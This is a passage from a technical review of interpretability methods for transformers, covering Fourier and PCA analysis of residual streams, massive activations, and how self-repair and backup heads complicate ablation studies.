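PCA of the embeddings would have found roughly the right number of dimensions, but it might not have found the individual frequencies, because it can mix frequencies that are equally strong, just as SVD can mix directions. The Fourier transform separates them because the researchers already knew which functions to look for.

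### Multiplication needs a different order

The result of a Fourier transform depends on the order of the tokens. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. In that order, multiplying two numbers adds their positions, counting from 0. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, or 5. A wave that is smooth along this list looks irregular along the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6.

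In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to a one-layer transformer that multiplies modulo 165. The 165 numbers can't all go in a single list of this kind, because multiplying by a number that shares a factor with 165 can send different inputs to the same output. So they sorted the numbers into eight classes by their greatest common divisor with 165. Multiplication is reversible within each class, so they could put its members in a suitable order and apply a Fourier transform.

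In the largest class, of 80 numbers, 8 of the 79 frequencies explained 97.0% of the variance in the embeddings. In a class of 40, 7 of the 39 explained 96.8%. The result is less striking in a class of 8, where 4 of the 7 explained 99.1%. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found a few dominant frequencies mainly in addition, and a bias towards sines or cosines in multiplication. The new ordering may explain part of that difference.

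PCA ignores order, so it gives a separate check. A class of 10 numbers can't need more than 9 components, however the model arranges them, so a low count isn't evidence by itself. Chen and colleagues therefore compared each class with random sets of the same size, which needed substantially more components to explain 95% of the variance.

They acknowledge that all this evidence is correlational. They also predicted the logits from the frequencies, explaining 71% of the variance for answers in the largest class and 99% in one of the smallest. Nobody has yet tested this model by keeping only the proposed directions and then removing only them, as Nanda and colleagues did for addition.

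### A predicted number of dimensions

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a transformer can organize its residual stream into few dimensions. Shai and colleagues calculated how many dimensions to expect before looking at the model.

Five hidden processes running side by side generated the text. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined which of 432 tokens appeared. The transformer received only the tokens, with nothing to show that each one stood for five symbols.

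To predict the next token, a model has to track what the text so far implies about each process. Three numbers describe this for one process, but a normalization condition fixes one of them, which leaves two dimensions. A model therefore needs $5\times2 = 10$ dimensions to track the five processes separately, and $3^5-1 = 242$ to track every combination of their states. If the processes are independent, the smaller representation loses no information, because the probability of any combination is the product of the probabilities for each process.

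The trained model needed 11 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance. The larger representation has 242 dimensions but would need only 135 to reach the same threshold, so 135 is the fair comparison. The main model's stream had only 120 dimensions and couldn't have held all 242, but the result was much the same in a model with 480.

They then tested whether each process had its own subspace by varying one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and running PCA on the resulting activations. If the five subspaces were perpendicular, their dimensions would add up to the dimension of the space they span together. The dimensions added up to 14, and the combined space had 12, so the subspaces overlapped only slightly.

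The embedding matrix had about 12 important singular values, not 10, which also fits the theory. Three processes had three possible symbols each and two had four, so telling the symbols apart takes $3\times2+2\times3 = 12$ dimensions. The embedding represents the current symbols, while the later stream represents what the whole text implies about the hidden states.

In another experiment, Shai and colleagues sometimes replaced the true token with a random one. The optimal beliefs about the five processes then depend on each other, so perfect prediction requires more than ten dimensions. The models still came to use about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with enough noise they later used more. A low count at an early checkpoint may therefore reflect the stage of training rather than the number of dimensions the task requires.

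These experiments show how the activations are arranged, but they don't remove any directions. The processes are also far simpler than language, where nobody knows the true number of factors.

### Two dimensions with 90% of the variance

On ordinary text, a model can appear to use fewer dimensions than it does. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) ran PCA on GPT-2 small's residual stream and found that two dimensions accounted for 90% of the variance after block 3. Salfati then kept only the leading components in blocks 3 to 8 and measured perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text.

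| Dimensions kept | Variance kept | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 (all) | 100% | 47 |

Even when the projection kept 99.9% of the variance, perplexity was three times as high as normal. This is a small study by one author at a company. Another of its tables gives results for GPT-2 blocks 15, 25 and 31, although the model has only 12 blocks. The projection results don't depend on that table.

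Salfati concludes that variance and importance are different things. They are, but the first token of each text may explain much of this particular result. In many models the stream at that position is enormously long. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove what follows. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and $\alpha$ a number from 0 to 1 that measures how closely the others line up with the first. Then

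$$\text{share of the first singular direction} \;\ge\; \frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R}.$$

Suppose a text has 256 tokens, the first vector has length 3,000, and the other 255 have length 50. Then $M$ is 9,000,000 and $R$ is 637,500, so one direction holds at least 93% of the total even if $\alpha$ is zero. Centring the vectors barely changes this. The matrix would look almost one-dimensional even if the other 255 tokens varied in every possible direction.

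*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured this effect by refitting PCA without the first position, on texts of up to 128 tokens.

| Model | Share of first component, all positions | Without the first position |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.66% | 3.89% |
| Pythia 160M | 92.41% | 88.16% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 95.65% | 91.60% |

Salfati describes no special treatment of the first token, so that token is probably the main reason two dimensions held 90% of the variance. If so, keeping eight components would preserve the first token almost perfectly and discard most of what distinguishes ordinary words from one another. The experiment is a good reason not to trust a percentage of variance, but it is weaker evidence on whether variance among ordinary tokens indicates importance. One could test this by fitting the PCA without the first position, leaving that position unaltered,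 and comparing the result with keeping 8, 64 or 256 random directions.

Dropping the first position isn't always enough in the Pythia models. In Pythia 160M, leaving out the tokenizer's special tokens as well made no difference. The remaining variance could come from other tokens with very long vectors or from a coordinate that is large at many tokens, and the table doesn't show which.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues interpret the low dimension of middle layers as a stage where the model compresses information. When they stopped the first layer's MLP in Llama 3 8B from writing to the first token, their entropy measure, which is near zero when one direction dominates, stayed at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This shows that the MLP's write to the first token causes the low entropy. It also weakens their interpretation, because if one token produces the effect, we can't infer from it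 whether the model compressed anything about the rest of the text.

*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the direction of the predicted token is nearly perpendicular to the main axes of variance, and still 73 to 82 degrees away from them at the last layer. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 89 degrees from any given axis. Chance would therefore produce an angle near 90 degrees, so such an angle is not evidence that the model deliberately separates the prediction from the main axes of variance.

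### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

The enormous vectors are long because of a few very large numbers in them. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, call a number in the stream a *massive activation* if it is larger than 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median size. Llama 2 7B has at most four in a text, in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. GPT-2 has them only at the first token, which fits the sharp drop in the table above.

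An *outlier dimension* is a coordinate that is unusually large at many tokens. Sun and colleagues found 10 of these in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which had massive activations. Leaving a few tokens out of PCA removes the effect of massive activations, but not that of outlier dimensions, because they are large at many tokens.

Massive activations behave like constants. Setting all four to zero in Llama 2 7B made perplexity infinite, but setting them to their average left it at 5.47. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the test on more models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) and found that zeroing isn't always harmful. It raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama 3.2 3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 4.91 to 5.28 in Falcon 2 11B. Replacing the values with their averages left perplexity unchanged in all three.

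So a direction can account for 90% of the variance, carry almost no information about the text and still be essential. As with the head that always adds 3, zero ablation and mean ablation give opposite results.

Researchers disagree about whether models need massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) tested the idea that they arise because one stream has to hold both intermediate work and the answer. Vemula trained models of 160 and 290 million parameters with a separate stream for each. The answer stream still developed an outlier at the first token, which Vemula takes as evidence that the outliers have a function.

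In the same study, however, normalizing the queries and keys in an ordinary 290-million-parameter model cut the largest coordinate from 28 times the median to 7 times and removed its concentration on the first token. All the models of that size had similar perplexities, between 55.4 and 57.7. A model can apparently learn to do without massive activations, but many finished models depend on them, and only that dependence matters when testing a finished model.

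Outlier dimensions are less well understood. Conjecture found that the same coordinates are outliers across tokens and layers in GPT-2. Setting them to zero greatly affects the loss, but Conjecture could not explain why. Vemula cites earlier research that traced these dimensions to token frequency during training.

Token frequency also shapes GPT-2's embedding table. More common tokens tend to have shorter vectors, and one coordinate, number 138, tracks frequency closely. In an SVD of the uncentred table, the first direction lies almost exactly along the average token vector, and a token's position along it also reflects how common the token is. The next two directions separate tokens that begin with a space from those that don't. These directions mostly reflect how the tokenizer splits text and how often each token occurs.

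*Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) limits outliers by centring the activations and then clipping the five coordinates with the most variance at three standard deviations. In the models it tested, the largest coordinate accounted for only about 9% of the variance on average, so there was less to correct than in GPT-2.

Clipping works poorly on a rare, huge value, because that value inflates the standard deviation. In the example with 256 tokens, suppose the first token's length of 3,000 lies entirely along one coordinate. That coordinate's standard deviation is about 187, so clipping reduces the spike only to about 560, and the coordinate still accounts for about a third of the variance. Removing such tokens before any clipping works better.

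### A procedure for finding the dimensions in use

1. Choose the object and the layer. For the embedding table, weight each token by how often it appears in the text of interest. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so make a separate copy before editing it, or the edit will change the output scores too.
2. Find the outliers. Plot the length of the stream at every position, and set aside the first token and any others that are many times longer than the median. Leave these tokens out of the PCA and unaltered in the ablations. Then check whether any single coordinate still holds a large share of the variance.
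3. Subtract the mean $\mu$ and run PCA on at least 20 tokens per dimension, drawn from many documents. Report the participation ratio and the number of components needed for 90%, 95% and 99% of the variance, with and without the outliers.
4. Keep only the candidate subspace. If $P$ is the projection onto it, replace each vector $x$ with $\mu + P(x-\mu)$ and measure the KL divergence and the change in loss on new text.
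5. Remove only the candidate subspace, by replacing $x$ with $x - P(x-\mu)$. This can shorten the vector, and normalization then enlarges whatever is left. If 95% of the squared length disappears, the rest becomes 4.5 times as large. Repeating the test with the original divisor shows how much of the damage comes from this rescaling.
6. Compare with random subspaces of equal size and, as with singular directions, of equal variance. Suppose 50 components out of 768 hold 40% of the variance. Fifty random directions hold only about 6.5%, and matching the variance takes about 307. If removing the 50 components still does more damage than removing those 307, the model relies on them more than their variance would suggest.

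Both ablations are necessary, because each can mislead without the other:

| Keeping only the subspace | Removing only the subspace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Little damage | Much damage | The model uses this subspace and little else |
| Little damage | Little damage | The same information is also available elsewhere |
| Much damage | Much damage | The model uses this subspace together with others |
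| Much damage | Little damage | The model hardly uses this subspace on this text |

Nanda and colleagues' ten directions belong in the first row. Salfati's experiment gives results only for the left-hand column, so it shows that GPT-2 needs more than its leading components, but not how much it needs those components.

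## Backup parts and joint removal

Suppose two attention heads are exact copies. Each adds 1 along the same direction, and a later MLP gives the correct answer a lead of 4 logits over the only other option whenever the total along that direction is at least 1. The loss is 0.018 nats with both heads in place, and it stays the same if either one is removed. Removing both eliminates the lead and raises the loss to 0.693 nats, the same as guessing between the two options. Someone who tests only one head at a time will therefore conclude that both are unused and can be deleted, even though the model needs one of them.

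### The interaction term

If $D(S)$ is the damage from removing a set of parts $S$, the *interaction* between parts A and B is

$$I(A,B) = D(\{A,B\}) - D(\{A\}) - D(\{B\}).$$

The interaction between the two copies is 0.675 nats. An interaction can also be negative. If head A finds a name and head B copies what A found, removing A, B or both does the same 0.675 nats of damage. The interaction is then 0.675 − (0.675 + 0.675) = −0.675 nats, because adding the two single damages counts the same damage twice.

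Testing every pair isn't always enough. With three copies of the head, removing any two does no damage, so all the pairwise interactions are zero, even though removing all three does cause damage.

Two parts can have a positive interaction even when neither compensates for the loss of the other. Suppose two heads each add 2 logits to the correct answer's lead, whatever the other does. Removing one raises the loss by 0.109 nats and removing both raises it by 0.675, an interaction of 0.457 nats, although the interaction in logits is zero. KL divergence has the same problem, because small KL values grow with the square of the change in logits. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) compares the KL from removing ten heads together with the sum of their separate KLs, for three types of sycophancy. The ratio was 0.963 for one type and 1.27 to 1.48 for the others, which the paper interprets as a sign that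 the heads depend on each other. But ten heads with equal, independent effects in the same direction would give a ratio of 10, so these ratios alone can't show whether the heads depend on each other.

Counting changed answers can also make heads look redundant when each has a partial effect. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed 21 Qwen-VL 7B heads that favour prior knowledge over what an image shows. Of the answers that flipped when all 21 were removed together, 85.5% did not flip when any single head was removed. Removing one head still moved the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 logits, which was too little to flip them.

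### Separating direct from total effect

A head can raise the correct token's logit directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, or indirectly, through later components that read its output. To separate the two:

1. Run the intact model. Save the head's output $c$ and the divisor $s$ of the final normalization.
2. Multiply $c/s$ by the correct token's row of the unembedding matrix, with any normalization gains folded in. The result is the head's *direct effect*.
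3. Ablate the head, let everything later recompute, and record the change in the correct token's logit. This is the *total effect* of the ablation.
4. Subtract the change in the head's direct effect from the total effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}.$$

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a head with a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit. If ablating the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for the other 0.3.

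This works best for heads near the output. An early head may have almost no direct effect and still matter a lot, because later heads use its output. Ablating it then does more damage than its direct effect predicts, and the formula gives a negative number. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and don't count it as repair.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) compared the direct and total effects of replacing a whole attention layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since later layers would also lose information they needed.

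Two responses explained the difference. Ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20 contribute more, a response called the *Hydra effect*. Some late MLPs also pushed down the logit of the most likely token less than they normally do. *The Hydra Effect* estimates that the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit at middle layers. The model was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation for backups.

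Rushing and Nanda found the same thing with single heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers were partly replaceable in this sense, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. On some tokens the model overcompensated, so removing the head raised the correct token's logit. For some heads in Pythia 410M, the direct effect on a token hardly predicted the effect of ablating the head.

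### Three sources of repair

The first source is the final normalization, which involves no backup at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, so normalization divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. If the divisor goes from $S$ to $S'$ and nothing else responds, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

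If the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S' = 1.02$, removing the head lowers the logit by only $0.51 - 0.30 = 0.21$. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. For one head in Pythia 160M, the divisor shrank on 91% of the selected tokens with resample ablation and on all of them with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough indication. It may be too high because they counted negative values as zero before averaging.

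The second source is *anti-erasure*. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama 7B, a single neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary with the text. For a head in Pythia 160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens.

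Much of this opposition is present before anyone removes a part. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families each layer partly reverses what the previous layer wrote, with an average cosine of about −0.2. The reversal grows with the size of the previous layer's contribution, so weakening one layer also weakens the opposition to it. They did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where other researchers have documented plenty of self-repair, so it can't fully explain self-repair.

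The third source is later heads that take over the function of removed ones. In the IOI task, some heads in GPT-2 small copy the correct name to the output, and backup heads copy it more strongly when those heads are removed. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup heads also copy names on their own in more general text. A head that seems to be a backup on one task may therefore have a primary role elsewhere.

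Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the second and third sources are really one. They asked four models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal $\lambda$ from those neurons between 1 (intact), 0 (no signal) and −1 (the signal from the opposite statement). For 68 of 81 later directions, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

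$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda.$$

A direction with an own contribution of 0 and $\gamma = -2$ subtracts 2 from the verdict in the intact model and nothing once the signal is gone. It helps by subtracting less, so nothing needs to switch on. Fifty-two of the 68 directions had a negative $\gamma$, as did all seven IOI heads in GPT-2 small that followed the law.

This matters for reading ablation results because such a direction looks harmful when removed from the intact model. Deleting it for that reason also removes protection against the loss of other parts. However, the evidence covers one question format, and the researchers chose directions whose token lists contained words for truth or falsehood. They also found that normalization explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked. That needn't contradict the 30% estimate, since they swapped in values from nearly identical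 statements, whereas Rushing and Nanda used unrelated text.

### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, split the result of an ablation on the IOI task into parts that add up exactly:

$$\text{harm} = \text{deficit} - \text{release} - \text{backup} - \text{normalization}.$$

Harm is the fall in the correct name's lead, and the deficit is the direct contribution removed. Release is the change in the contribution of *copy-suppression heads*, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict. Backup is the change in the contribution of all the remaining heads and MLPs. When the researchers removed ten name-copying heads from GPT-2 XL, the model compensated for 0.97 logits of the deficit. Release accounted for 0.32 of this, backup for 0.51, and normalization for the rest.

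They then removed similar amounts from six Pythia models and tested them on 2,000 new prompts. For the last column, they held the outputs of the copy-suppression heads and the main backup heads at their original values, so that the removal could not change them.

| Pythia model | Deficit (logits) | Harm | Harm with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
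| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models recovered slightly more than the removed contribution. The three larger ones lost more than half of it, even though blocking the responses worsened their results too. Gupta and colleagues suggest that many small responses partly cancel in large models, but they haven't tested this. One task and one trained model per size is limited evidence. Still, it would be unwise to delete a kind of head from a large model just because it was dispensable in a small one.

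### Removing the main part first

A backup that contributes nothing until another part fails is invisible to any test of single parts in the intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves this with a small construction. Let $q$ be 1 when the main part is present and 0 when it is missing, let $a$ be the backup's activation, and let the output be

$$q + (1-q)\,a.$$

While $q = 1$, removing the backup has no effect, and the gradient with respect to $a$ is exactly zero. The backup therefore gets the same score as a part with no connection to the output, under both ablation and Taylor importance.

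The paper's score for a candidate $u$ is the growth in its effect once the main set $S$ has gone:

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's logits, $z_M$ is the logits after removing the set $M$, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the average squared size of a change, weighted by the Fisher matrix of the intact model. The two heads that each add 2 logits independently would score zero, apart from any change in normalization, which avoids the false interaction that appears in the loss.

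In GPT-2 small, removing the three main name-copying heads lowered the correct name's lead only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The score ranked a random backup head above a random other head 94% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three other heads that did similar damage at similar depths didn't reveal the backups, so the result isn't just a general response to damage.

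As a further check, the researchers removed the main heads and froze the eight top-scoring candidates at their original outputs. The lead fell by another 0.90 logits, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads instead. Freezing is a useful test because it keeps the candidates in the model and only stops them from responding to the removal.

The method takes little compute. With $N$ candidates, it needs $2N+2$ runs over the test prompts, which take about six minutes for the 1,024 heads of Llama 3.1 8B. But it was much less accurate outside this well-studied circuit. In twelve tests on four kinds of mechanism, the ranking agreed with measured repair in eleven, but the average agreement was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect. The method also requires someone to specify the main part, and when two heads are identical, neither stands out as the one to remove first.

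### Whether another head could do the job

Self-repair is what a model does without help. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Does Not Mean Useful*, ask what another head could do if someone adjusted it. They remove head $i$, multiply the output of head $j$ in the same layer by whatever factor $\alpha$ works best on that input, and calculate

$$S_{i\to j}(x) = 1 - \frac{\min_\alpha D_{i\to j}(x;\alpha)}{D_i^{\text{drop}}(x)}.$$

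*Conditional functional substitutability* is one minus a ratio of KL divergences. The denominator is the divergence after removing part $i$ alone, and the numerator is the divergence that remains with the best adjustment of part $j$. If removing a head produces a divergence of 0.010 nats and the best adjustment of another head reduces it to 0.004, the score is 0.6.

In a vision transformer, similar heads were not better substitutes for each other. The rank correlation between substitutability and similarity was −0.005 for the heads' weights, 0.009 for their outputs and 0.018 for their attention patterns. Taylor importance had a stronger correlation with substitutability, but it was only 0.24. These results give little support to pruning methods that merge heads because they are similar. The sample was small, with 12 images, six heads from each of 12 layers, and five possible substitutes for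 each head.

The best substitute also changes from image to image. For a typical head, the most frequent one was best on 31% of 32 images. Picking at random from five candidates would give about 29%, so heads rarely had a fixed substitute. The choices mostly stayed the same after a slight change of colour, so they weren't entirely random.

Much of the recovery comes from choosing $\alpha$ separately for each image. With $\alpha$ chosen this way, the best substitute recovered 37% of the damage on average, but substitutes chosen at random or by simpler rules still recovered 20% to 26%.

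In the Qwen2.5 family, average substitutability rose from 0.27 in the 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.44 in the 14-billion-parameter model, measured on 32 passages of text. This and the finding that larger Pythia models show less self-repair can both be true, because a large model may contain a head that could replace the missing one after the right adjustment, without that adjustment ever happening on its own.

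### Every subset of twelve heads

Chen and colleagues also tested removing heads in groups. The last layer of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 has only 12 heads, so they could try every way of keeping three, six or nine. For each of 448 images, they picked the subset with the lowest KL divergence and compared it with the heads with the highest Taylor importance.

| Heads kept | KL, best subset | KL, Taylor ranking | Reduction |
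|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 12 | 0.081 | 0.212 | 62% |
| 6 of 12 | 0.013 | 0.051 | 75% |
| 9 of 12 | 0.003 | 0.014 | 81% |

The gap is large, but the comparison heavily favours the best subset, because it is chosen separately for each image after testing up to 924 subsets on that image. No deployed model could do this, and Chen and colleagues call the result an upper bound. Classification accuracy differed by less than one percentage point at each size. The published results don't include how well the best single subset does across all the images, which an engineer would also want to know.

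A more realistic test used a small network that predicts which heads to keep, based on the residual stream entering the layer. After training on 4,096 images, the network chose heads that gave a KL divergence 43% to 49% lower than Taylor ranking did on the same 448 test images. So part of the gap doesn't depend on seeing the answer first. These results cover only one layer of an image model, and the masking didn't make the model faster.

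### Affordable ways to search for groups

Trying every subset is hopeless for a whole model. Even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and about $2^{144}$ subsets.

**Greedy removal with rescoring** removes the head whose removal does the least damage, rescores the rest, and repeats. Given two copies of a head, it removes one without damage, and rescoring then shows that the other has become essential, which a single round of scoring would miss. Removing 100 of 1,024 heads this way takes about 97,000 runs over the test data. The method can still fail to remove two heads whose effects cancel, because removing either one alone gives a large KL divergence.

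*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* describes a greedy search for important heads, which at each step picks the head whose removal does the *most* damage. Removing either copy alone does no damage at first, so this search can miss both.

**Learned gates**, which Voita, Nam and their colleagues used to sort heads, account for joint effects because all the gates are adjusted at once. Nam and colleagues' results varied from fit to fit, so a single fit is weak evidence about either of two duplicate heads. If the penalty is on the sum of the gates, it is the same whether both duplicates have gates of 0.5 or one has a gate of 1 and the other 0. In the first case, an analyst who deletes every head with a gate below 0.6 deletes both duplicates.

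**Random subsets with regression** is a method that removes many random groups of heads and fits a linear model that gives each head a share of the damage. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) did this for 1,152 heads with 200 subsets, removing about 5% of the heads each time. Using fewer subsets than heads can work if few heads matter. The paper describes the linear model as a way to rank heads, not as a claim that they act independently.

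Scoring heads by removing random subsets of them is poor at finding backups. When each subset removes 5% of the heads, a particular pair is removed together in only about one subset in 400. If two heads are copies of each other and removing both does 0.675 nats of damage, each would score only 5% of that, or 0.034 nats, even with unlimited subsets. Removing half of the heads each time would raise the score to 0.34 nats, but few models still work with that many heads missing. Adding a term for every pair of heads would mean estimating 662,976 more numbers.

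*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits its regression on 80% of the subsets and checks the predictions on the other 20%, which is good practice for anyone using this method. A good fit shows that, over the subsets tested, the damage from removing several parts together is mostly the sum of the damage from removing each one. However, one rare pair of parts that back each other up would barely affect the fit.

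### Before accepting that a part is unused

A study that lists unused parts should at least report the damage from removing all of them together, measured on text not used to make the list. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a good design for testing joint removal. In separate tests, it removes five heads that copy repeated text, the rest of their group, and the whole group, and compares each result with removing random sets of heads from outside the group. The damage from removing the whole group did not equal the sum of the damage from removing its two parts.

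For each task that matters, the analyst should next remove the main components and measure the candidate's effect again, once with the final normalization free and once with it fixed. If the effect grows, the candidate is a backup. To check that the model is responding to what was lost and not just to the size of the disturbance, the analyst can use a control like the one in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which applies changes as large as the real ablation but unrelated to what the removed block computed. In the image model that paper studied, compensation depended on what the block computed.

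No one can test a part's removal with every possible set of other parts missing, so the analyst should report which sets they tried. "Removing this head does no harm while the rest of the model is intact" is enough for an engineer who will delete only that head. If the engineer later decides to delete a second head too, the first result no longer covers the plan, and they have to test removing the second head from a model that already lacks the first.
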